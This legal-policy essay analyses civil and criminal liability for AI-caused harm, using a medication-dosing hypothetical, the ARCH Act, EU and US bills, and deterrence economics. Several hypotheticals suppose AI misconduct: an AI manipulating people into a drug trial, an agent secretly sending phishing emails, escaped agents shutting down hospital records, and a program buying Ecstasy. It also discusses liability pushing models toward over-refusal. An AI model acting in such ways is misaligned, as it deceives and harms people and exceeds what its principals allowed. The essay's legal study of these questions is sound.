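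Strict liability alone would not deter a company from risks it could never pay for. If a model killed a million people, its developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated them all. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system has trouble recruiting volunteers for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and for the risk, revealed by the incident, that a similar system might do something far worse.

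How well this works depends on how often near misses happen. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss. If there are only ten, they can account for one ten times as large, which may be too little to change what a developer does.

Courts ordinarily award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil expects the proposal to require legislation. The Constitution may also be an obstacle. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not parties to the lawsuit. The damages Weil proposes would reflect injuries that nobody has suffered, though the Court has let juries consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused. The MPC would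 not prevent these damages, even though they would punish a company without proof of fault.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI companies, mostly because strict liability makes them pay for all the harm their models cause while others enjoy many of the benefits. In one of his examples, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user uses the answer to harm himself, it will make the model refuse too often. But if it pays only when giving the answer was unjustified, it has a reason to weigh the benefits of answering against the risks.

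Weil has replied that governments should subsidize useful AI separately. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the developer's choice about this particular answer. Legislatures are also unlikely to subsidize individual answers.

He also imagines a university that takes a developer's model and negligently retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. A general strict liability rule would make the original developer pay for a wrong diagnosis, even if it had no reason to doubt the university's competence. The developer in the dosing case could likewise object to paying if the deployer never tested a dose.

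Existing precedents also give Weil little help. Courts have mostly applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them, and have refused to extend it to gun sales. Even the argument from uncommon use may weaken as more companies learn to build powerful models.

A further objection is that strict liability gives a company no financial reason to reduce losses beyond what it can pay. Suppose a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost a trillion dollars and the other five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it gains nothing financially by choosing the safer release. Under negligence, that choice might persuade a jury that the company was careful. Weil designed his punitive damages for losses that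 exceed a company's assets, but they depend on a smaller accident happening first.

Negligence law may also be broader than Weil allows. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. A court could likewise find a developer negligent for releasing a model at all. But that reasoning applies to products nobody should use, so it would do little for the family in the dosing case, where the tool might have saved more patients than it harmed and the deployer had tested it thoroughly. Weil is right that some victims would recover nothing. He and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether compensating them justifies the burden on everyone else.

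Ramakrishnan's proposal would narrow the gap. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by inventing plainly inaccurate medical information, he would let the jury infer negligence without further evidence, or would even require the company to prove it was careful. A tenfold opioid dose would very likely count as a malfunction. The careful deployer could then produce its test records, much as it could under a due-care defence to a criminal charge.

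### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for states to adopt on 24 July 2026 (Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*). The bill, called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* or ARCH Act, declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, so a court would not have to apply the Restatement tests. A developer would be liable for "catastrophic harm" regardless of fault, and could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

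Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or accumulate over twelve months across all of one developer's models. These thresholds exclude nearly every AI injury that prosecutors have taken an interest in so far.

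| Event | Would the harm be catastrophic? |
|---|---|
| One patient dies in the dosing case | No |
| The shooting at Florida State University: two dead, six injured | No |
| The shooting in British Columbia: eight dead | No |
| A faulty update sends tenfold doses to 400 hospitals and kills 150 patients | Yes |
| Escaped agents shut down hospital records across a state, and nobody dies | Probably, as a disruption of infrastructure |

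The cumulative rule could nevertheless cover a popular chatbot. A model that answers three million medical questions a day and makes one fatal error in every ten million answers would cause about 110 deaths a year. As under the MPC's "probable consequence" test, the developer of a more dangerous but less popular model could escape liability. Proof would also be difficult, because the family of one patient would have to show that the developer's models had killed at least 99 other people in the same twelve months.

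Only frontier developers are liable. A company is a frontier developer if it has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run and develops, maintains or controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. Each state could change the 10²⁶ figure. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can seek contributions from the others.

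The Act exempts independent deployers, cloud providers, resellers, users and accredited universities, though other laws still apply to them. The deployer of the medication tool would owe nothing under the Act even if the tool killed 150 patients, unless the deployer had also developed the model or shared management with its developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. The Act would void contracts that make those firms reimburse the developer.

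A developer that publishes its model's weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, for five years after release. Publishing the weights therefore does not end the developer's liability, as it could under rules that depend on the power to stop an injury. This rule is slightly less strict than the one for other models, which has no such time limit and does not mention foreseeability.

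Victims and the state's attorney general could both sue. The attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involved critical infrastructure. The Act does not define a violation, so the maximum for 100 deaths might be $5 million or $500 million.

The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would probably help the family of a single patient more. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and it lists factors for deciding whether a model is defective.

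An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or over at least $1 billion in property damage, if the developers had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

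### Where the law stands in December 2026

The biggest change is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI* notes that it brings software within no-fault product liability for the first time, whether sold alone or built into something else. AI system providers can be liable just as manufacturers of physical goods are (Product Law Perspective, 2026). According to Pinsent Masons, the 1985 directive continues to govern older products, so a medication tool that went on sale in November 2026 would ordinarily stay under it.

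The claimant must still prove a defect, but the new directive makes this easier. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one, although the company can rebut the presumption. Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* predicts a significant effect on companies that make AI medical devices.

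Under the directive, the careful deployer in the dosing case would probably have to pay, because patients are entitled to expect a medication tool not to display tenfold overdoses. The developer could be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. In most member states, a company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak if the defect went unnoticed only because nobody happened to test a particular phrasing.

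Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The last ground is strict liability, though it still requires a defect. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it (PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*). Otherwise, it could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

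In the dosing case, a court would have to decide whether writing instructions for the model and connecting it to prescriptions counted as a substantial modification. If they did not, the family might have to sue the developer even though the deployer chose the medical use. The bill does not appear to have left the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Among newer federal proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft could block a state version of the ARCH Act, depending on its final wording.

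New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers strictly liable for injuries to users, even if they had taken all reasonable care. It went to the Appropriations Committee on 19 October and was still there in mid-November, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill fits the suicide cases better than the dosing case, where the user is a nurse and the person who dies is her patient. Because it would impose liability without fault for text, it would also face the First Amendment objection.

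Weil helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island. Under it, a developer would be liable if its system did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor a firm that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it (Weil 2025, *The Case for AI Liability*). His example is an agent that a user tells to start a profitable business and that secretly sends phishing emails. In the dosing case, a human who calculated a tenfold dose would probably be negligent, but the developer could argue that the deployer should have foreseen dosing errors. A 2026 Rhode Island bill on liability for AI injuries, H 8052, went to the House Judiciary Committee in February (FastDemocracy, *HB 8052*) and does not appear to have advanced.

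### What a conviction adds

A civil judgment can compensate the patient's family, which a fine paid to the state does not. But a civil judgment carries no prison term, criminal record or condemnation.

Civil liability also depends on who sues and how much the law awards for the victim's death. In many states, wrongful death damages depend heavily on the income the victim would have provided, so the death of a retired patient may cost a company little. A family can settle before a court decides liability, as the parties did in *Garcia*, but a prosecutor can bring a criminal case without the family's agreement. Companies can usually insure against ordinary damages, but generally not against criminal fines.

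Some losses would be too large for any company to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether AI companies could pay about $20 billion, which insurers could cover entirely or mostly. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict but capped liability for developers, modelled on nuclear power, so that insurers would be willing to cover it. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but does little to prevent a catastrophe. A criminal fine would not solve this problem either, since a bankrupt company cannot pay it.

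A legislature can impose both civil and criminal liability for the same injuries. In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties called for both kinds of liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### When a civil penalty counts as punishment

A legislature cannot avoid the constitutional protections for criminal defendants just by calling a punishment civil, but courts rarely reject the label. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), oil escaped from a drilling site in Oklahoma, and the operator, L.O. Ward, reported the spill as the law required. The Coast Guard then imposed a $500 penalty under a statute that did not require fault. Ward argued that using his report against him violated his right not to incriminate himself in a criminal case. The Supreme Court held that the penalty was civil,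 and that only "the clearest proof" of a punitive purpose or effect could override Congress's choice to label it that way.

Courts look for that proof with seven factors from *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963). They ask whether the sanction restrains a person, whether it has historically counted as punishment, whether it depends on a guilty state of mind, whether it serves retribution and deterrence, whether the conduct is already a crime, whether the sanction has another purpose, and whether it is excessive for that purpose. Prison after a finding of wrongdoing would almost certainly count as criminal punishment, but a monetary penalty seldom does. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Court allowed the government to prosecute bankers for conduct that had already led them to pay civil penalties and accept bans from banking.

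Under the state-of-mind factor, a penalty that requires no proof of fault looks less like punishment, so removing the fault requirement would help a state that adopted the ARCH Act's penalties defend them as civil. An AI company could answer that the Act already provides damages for victims, so the penalties must serve some other purpose. It could also cite the absence of a cap when critical infrastructure is involved. A court would probably still call the penalties civil, because deterring dangerous activity is a legitimate purpose of civil regulation.

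A penalty can also be partly punitive and still be civil. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the ban on excessive fines can apply to these penalties. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that a federal agency seeking civil penalties for securities fraud must prove its case to a jury. An AI company could therefore challenge an enormous civil penalty as disproportionate without persuading the court that it was a criminal sentence.

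If a court decided that a penalty was criminal, the government would have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt and could not try the defendant twice for the same offence. In a state with the MPC's text, it would not necessarily have to prove fault, because the sanction would still be only money and section 2.05 allows a legislature to impose a fine without fault if the offence is a violation.

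## Arguments for and against convicting without fault when the injury is grave

The Model Penal Code lets a state fine a careful company over a patient's death but not convict it of a crime, whether the company's product killed one patient or ten thousand. Defenders of this limit say that a blameless defendant does not become blameworthy because more people died. Critics say that criminal law exists to prevent deaths, and that the limit is especially hard to justify for companies, which cannot go to prison.

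### Why the injustice depends on the sanction

Herbert Packer, a Stanford law professor, argued in 1962 that punishing people without regard to their state of mind is unjust because a conviction carries a stigma that a blameless person does not deserve. He also argued that it is ineffective, because someone who had no idea anything was wrong has not shown himself to be dangerous, and the threat of punishment would not have changed what he did. Packer added in a later passage, quoted by Larkin in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, that people should be able to arrange their affairs with reasonable assurance of staying clear of the criminal law. Under the sample offence, a careful deployer has no such assurance unless it stays out of medicine.

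Packer's claim about effectiveness is the weaker of the two. *Rationale of the Mens Rea Requirement*, a section of a criminal law textbook, calls such arguments "only partly persuasive" because punishing someone who could not have been deterred may still be useful. For example, a company that sees a careful competitor convicted might test its own product for longer.

In 1952, Herbert Wechsler, who led the drafting of the MPC, accepted that there may be practical reasons to dispense with proof of fault where the penalty is light, defendants usually know what they are doing, and proving fault would take much litigation. Large injustices would then be rare. But he thought these reasons should persuade nobody "where any major sanction is involved". Wrongly imprisoning someone for five years is a much greater injustice than wrongly fining them $500, however badly the victim was hurt.

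Hogan (1975) argued that the gravity of the harm is a reason to require fault. Britain's House of Lords had held that polluting a river was a strict liability offence, and placed it among acts that are "not criminal in any real sense". Hogan replied that polluting a river is more antisocial than shoplifting, and nobody had suggested making shoplifting a strict liability crime. A legislature that wrote the sample offence would face a similar objection, because it could not easily say that a patient's death is serious enough for a felony and also that the conviction is only a regulatory formality.

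Still, criminal law often lets the harm affect the sentence. Simons imagines two equally careless people who distribute an adulterated drug. One causes a death and gets two years in prison, while the other causes none and gets six months. If bad luck can add eighteen months to a sentence, it can arguably also justify a small criminal fine for a distributor who was not careless at all.

This question is difficult for anyone who thinks punishment should depend on culpability, though not for people who think it should depend only on harm. Simons answers that a theory based on culpability has to limit the role of luck somewhere, and that making someone a criminal may be a more serious decision than lengthening a criminal's sentence. The MPC draws its line in nearly the same place, since it would let a court fine the unlucky distributor without making him a criminal.

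### Wootton's case for prevention

Barbara Wootton, an economist and longtime London magistrate, argued in her lectures *Crime and the Criminal Law* (Wootton, 1963) that courts should try to prevent harmful acts rather than punish wickedness. "A man is equally dead and his relatives equally bereaved", she said, whether someone stabbed him or an incompetent driver ran him over.

Her main evidence was that in 1961 courts convicted 299 people of causing death by dangerous driving, more than five times as many as they convicted of murder. She thought that in a world full of machines, carelessness was doing at least as much damage as deliberate wrongdoing, and that traditional criminal law had not adapted to this. A similar argument could be made about a medication tool that thousands of nurses use.

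Wootton thought that the law considered a defendant's state of mind at the wrong time. In her view, a conviction should mean only that the defendant committed a prohibited act, and the court should then consider intention or carelessness when deciding how to prevent a repetition. She did not propose applying this to every crime at once, and admitted that theft would be hard to define without a mental element.

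Wootton's approach suits AI models in that their errors tend to recur. A driver is unlikely to repeat a freak accident, but a model that misread an unusual phrasing will probably misread it again, however careful the deployer was, and other hospitals may be using the same version. Somebody needs the power to make the deployer fix the model, but a regulator can order a recall and a civil court can issue an injunction without convicting anyone. Her argument therefore supports intervening after a blameless death more than it supports convicting the deployer of a felony.

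H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, was her most important critic. He agreed that punishment should prevent crime, but thought fairness limits whom the state may punish for that purpose. People should be liable only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. A state can pursue prevention within this limit without contradiction, just as it can try to reduce crime while refusing to torture suspects. Hart saw strict liability for minor offences as a compromise in which the state accepts some injustice for efficiency.

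He also thought that Wootton's system would give officials too much discretion. If accidents counted as offences, the police could investigate every accidental blow, and people would find it harder to predict when the state might interfere with their lives. The sample offence would also leave too much to officials' discretion. Prosecutors could not charge every company whose model contributed to a serious injury, so they would have to choose between, say, a hospital supplier and the owner of the recipe website, with no guidance from the statute.

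Hart's other objection concerned stigma. While convictions still express society's condemnation, it is wrong to convict people who could not have helped what they did. But if convictions lose that meaning, the law loses part of its authority and its power to deter. Wootton would accept that loss of meaning, because she wanted people to stop thinking of convictions as punishment for wickedness. But a state that enacted the sample offence would not be reforming the rest of its criminal law. People would still understand "felony" as they do now, so the careful deployer would bear its full stigma.

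Critics of the limit can also point out that American law often ignores it. *The Myth of Morality*, an essay on moral fault in criminal law, finds that crimes without individual moral fault are pervasive, though it counts crimes of negligence among them. The drug-death and felony murder laws support that view. But a common practice can still be unjust. According to *Punishment Without Culpability*, even when the Supreme Court was most willing to allow the punishment of people who are not culpable, it said it believed such punishment was unjust.

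### Whether companies suffer stigma as people do

Hart's argument from fairness is about people, who can lose years of their only life in prison. A company feels no shame, and a fine makes its shareholders somewhat poorer. A legislature might therefore keep the MPC's limit for individuals and drop it for companies.

A conviction can still do a company serious damage. The legal scholar J. Ll. J. Edwards, cited by Wootton, warned that even a minor trading conviction may be disastrous for a merchant. The best-known modern example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. After a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, the firm stopped auditing public companies, and thousands of employees who had destroyed no documents lost their jobs. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew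 it was doing wrong.

Andersen was an unusual case, since an auditor's business depends almost entirely on its reputation. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff later examined public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that companies that had broken environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so investors apparently expected no further loss from a damaged reputation. Makers of medication software would probably suffer more reputational harm, because hospitals would worry about their own patients. But hospitals would worry as soon as they heard about the death, whether or not a court convicted anyone.

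The argument that companies suffer little stigma also weakens the case for convicting them. If a conviction does not condemn a company, a civil penalty of the same size would do as well, but if it does, it should matter whether the company deserved condemnation. Slabe similarly objects that convicting careful companies would weaken the condemnation that careless ones receive.

A supporter of the sample offence could answer that a felony conviction has practical effects, such as excluding a company from public contracts, but legislatures can attach most of these effects directly to a civil judgment. Convicting a careful company is unjust, but much less so than imprisoning a careful engineer, so the MPC's limit is easier to defend for individuals than for companies.

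### Strict liability with immunity for meeting a standard

Feiler (2023) proposes a compromise in *The Artificially Intelligent Trolley Problem* (UC Law Science and Technology Journal). He would make an AI system's creators, owners and users strictly liable for what it does, but also create standards that could give them immunity. He imagines a self-driving car that must either run over five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger, and it kills the pedestrians. So many people helped build and use the car that he thinks it impractical to determine each person's state of mind.

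The immunity could make this liability much closer to a fault rule. Suppose the standard for medication software requires a test on 10,000 sample prescriptions, a fixed upper limit on doses and a pharmacist's approval. A careful deployer that meets the standard is immune, while one that never tested a dose is guilty. A negligence rule would probably produce the same results, but a jury would decide what counts as reasonable care, whereas under the immunity the legislature or a regulator defines it in advance. Simons describes some strict liability as a "rule-like" form of negligence for this reason.

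The two rules give different results where the standard does not match reasonable care. Suppose an outside laboratory faked the deployer's test results and the deployer had every reason to trust the laboratory. The deployer has not met the standard, so it is guilty without fault. Now suppose the product lead's tool passed every required test, but she knew that it confused milligrams with micrograms in cases the tests did not cover. She is immune from the strict offence even though she was reckless. The legislature would have to make clear that her immunity does not extend to manslaughter.

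It is also hard to write a standard for a model that people can use for almost anything and that its developer replaces every few months. Standards for particular uses, such as setting doses, are more realistic.

Feiler's inclusion of users is harder to defend. In the dosing case, the nurse is a user, and unless a standard protected her, she could be guilty of a crime for giving a patient the dose shown on the screen. In a state with the MPC's text, though, the offence would be only a violation unless the statute overrode section 2.05.

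Australia's federal criminal code protects careful defendants differently, through a defence of reasonable mistake of fact. Leader-Elliott (2002), in *Commonwealth Criminal Code*, notes that the defence is narrow because the defendant must actually have made a mistake. The careful deployer might struggle to meet that requirement, since nobody on its staff had any belief about this patient's dose. It would have to argue that its general belief in the tool's accuracy was a mistake of fact.

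Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, start from the same difficulty as Feiler but reach a different conclusion. They imagine a program that buys supplies for college dormitories, learns from its users that it can shop more widely, and eventually buys Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They find a coherent theoretical case for punishing the AI system itself, but conclude that modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with more civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with less disruption.

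### What each rule leads a company to do

A calculation shows what strict liability can achieve that negligence cannot. Suppose a firm gains $0.8 million, before safety costs, by deploying a model. The model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $2 million. Spending $0.5 million on safety cuts the chance to 1 per cent and the expected harm to $1 million.

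Care is worth its cost, because spending $0.5 million prevents $1 million of expected harm. But even a careful deployment leaves society worse off, because it brings $0.8 million in benefits and $1.5 million in care costs and expected harm. The best outcome here is for the firm not to deploy the model.

The table shows the firm's expected profit under each rule, in millions of dollars, assuming that a liable firm pays for the whole harm if it can, that courts always recognize proper care, and that only the firm benefits from the model.

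| The firm's choice | Negligence, firm can pay in full | Strict liability, firm can pay in full | Negligence, firm has $30m | Strict liability, firm has $30m | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with care | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Deploy without care | −1.2 | −1.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under negligence, a firm that can pay damages in full takes care and deploys the model. It owes nothing if the harm occurs, so it makes $0.3 million while society loses $0.7 million. Under strict liability, the firm must count the expected harm as its own cost, so it stays out of the market. This is the economic version of Weil's complaint that negligence law does not address whether a company should have deployed the model at all.

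A firm with only $30 million behaves differently, because it can never lose more than that. Under strict liability, deploying without care costs it an expected $0.6 million in damages and leaves a profit of $0.2 million. Taking care would cost $0.5 million but reduce expected damages by only $0.3 million, so the firm deploys without care, the worst choice for society. Negligence works better for this firm, because spending $0.5 million on care frees it from the full $0.6 million in expected damages.

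### Which of these results needs criminal law

Civil damages are enough to deter a firm that can pay them in full, and a conviction would only add to the loss the firm already weighs when deciding how to act.

The smaller firm is the harder case, because it could not pay a criminal fine either. Compulsory insurance might change its decision. If the law required $100 million of cover before deployment, an insurer that could check the firm's precautions would have to charge at least $1 million if the firm took care and $2 million if it did not. The firm would lose money either way, so it would not deploy.

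The threat of prison could also change the decision, since it does not depend on the firm's assets. Suppose the owner would rather lose $20 million than go to prison. If she could go to prison for negligence, the 2 per cent chance of harm would add $0.4 million to the cost of deploying without care, turning a $0.2 million profit into a loss. Deploying with care would still break even. Strict criminal liability would add $0.2 million to the cost of deploying with care as well, so she would not deploy. Strict liability therefore does slightly better in this example, but it does so by threatening a careful person with prison, and compulsory insurance would have the same result.

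The best economic argument for a penalty beyond damages is that many injuries go unnoticed. The effects of a wrong dose, for example, may look like the patient's illness. If victims discover the cause and sue in only one case out of four, even a firm that can pay damages in full can expect to gain $0.3 million by deploying without care under strict liability. A legislature could respond with larger civil penalties. Criminal investigators can also search for evidence that a family's lawyer might never obtain, but they could do that under an offence that requires negligence.

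### What convicting careful companies would cost

Suppose 1,000 firms deploy models with these risks, and 800 take care while 200 do not. On average, the careful firms cause eight disasters and the careless ones four. Under a strict liability offence, courts would convict all twelve firms, two-thirds of them blameless. If every firm took care, there would be ten disasters, and all ten convicted firms would be blameless.

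A negligence offence would miss some guilty firms. If prosecutors could prove negligence against only one of the four careless firms, strict liability would convict the other three, but also eight firms that had taken due care. Requiring the company to prove due care would do much better, because most of those eight could produce their test records and most of the four careless firms could not.

Convictions could also keep useful products off the market. If the firm in the example instead gained $1.6 million by deploying, and took care, both it and society would come out $0.1 million ahead after expected harm. The firm would therefore deploy under civil strict liability. But if a conviction would also lose it $20 million in contracts, a 1 per cent chance of conviction would add an expected cost of $0.2 million. That exceeds the firm's $0.1 million gain, so it would abandon a product worth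 having.

Even civil strict liability can prevent useful deployments if other people share the benefits. In the first example, suppose the medication tool also prevents nurses' errors that would have cost patients $1 million. A careful deployment would then leave society $0.3 million better off, but the firm would still expect to lose $0.7 million, so it would not deploy. Ramakrishnan makes much the same objection to Weil's proposal.

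Deterring people does less harm where the underlying conduct is already a crime. Simons cites the judge and economist Richard Posner, who called such avoidance "steering clear". Society loses nothing if the felony murder rule frightens someone out of robbing a bank. But if the sample offence frightens a company out of hospital software, patients may lose a tool that makes fewer mistakes than nurses do.

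### How thin the evidence is

No study seems to have measured whether strict criminal liability makes AI companies safer, and research on other industries is of limited help. *Strict Liability Abolition* (Serota, 2023) reviews decades of social science and finds little reason to believe that removing fault requirements promotes public safety. Hasnas, a Georgetown professor, argues that public welfare offences are "at best pointless and at worst counterproductive". But much of the general research on deterrence concerns individuals, and a large company with lawyers may respond to a new statute more readily than a person would.

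South Korea has come closer to testing criminal liability for officers. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022 and allows courts to imprison the owner or chief executive for at least a year after a fatal workplace accident. The country had reason to try this, with 4.31 fatal accidents per 100,000 workers in 2021, compared with 1.46 in fifteen EU countries in 2018 (Kang 2022, *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*). The Act isn't a pure strict liability law, because it lists duties on matters such as staffing, budgets and accident prevention (Korea Legislation Research Institute).

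At first the Act covered only firms with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth more than 5 billion won. Park, Woo and Lee, in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, compared how accident rates changed in covered and uncovered firms between 2017 and 2023. They found no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths. Rates of occupational disease fell significantly in construction, but many such diseases take years to develop, so the Act may not be the reason.

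The study covers only two years of enforcement, and the comparison may not account for all the differences between large and small firms. Firms also had a year's notice of the Act, so some may have improved before it took effect. The study therefore cannot rule out a benefit.

The raw figures also leave it unclear whether the Act reduced deaths. Daum News' *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* reports that workplace deaths fell 7.1 per cent, from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023, but the government was reluctant to credit the Act. Bizhankook points out that construction starts fell by about 24 per cent in 2023, so fewer people may have died because there was less building work.

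Critics in Korea also say that the Act has encouraged paperwork. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quotes a complaint that everyone on building sites is busy producing records to protect the chief executive. Such paperwork is more likely under an offence with a due-care defence than under pure strict liability, where no document can prevent a conviction. An AI company that could plead due care would have good reason to keep test records, but a court would have to check that the tests had changed something about the product.

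The evidence for inspections is better. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it had not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more, with no detectable loss of jobs. The inspectors came whether or not anyone had been hurt, and they could impose civil penalties. A regulator could pick hospitals at random, enter difficult prescriptions into their medication tools, and might find the confusion between milligrams and micrograms before it killed a patient.
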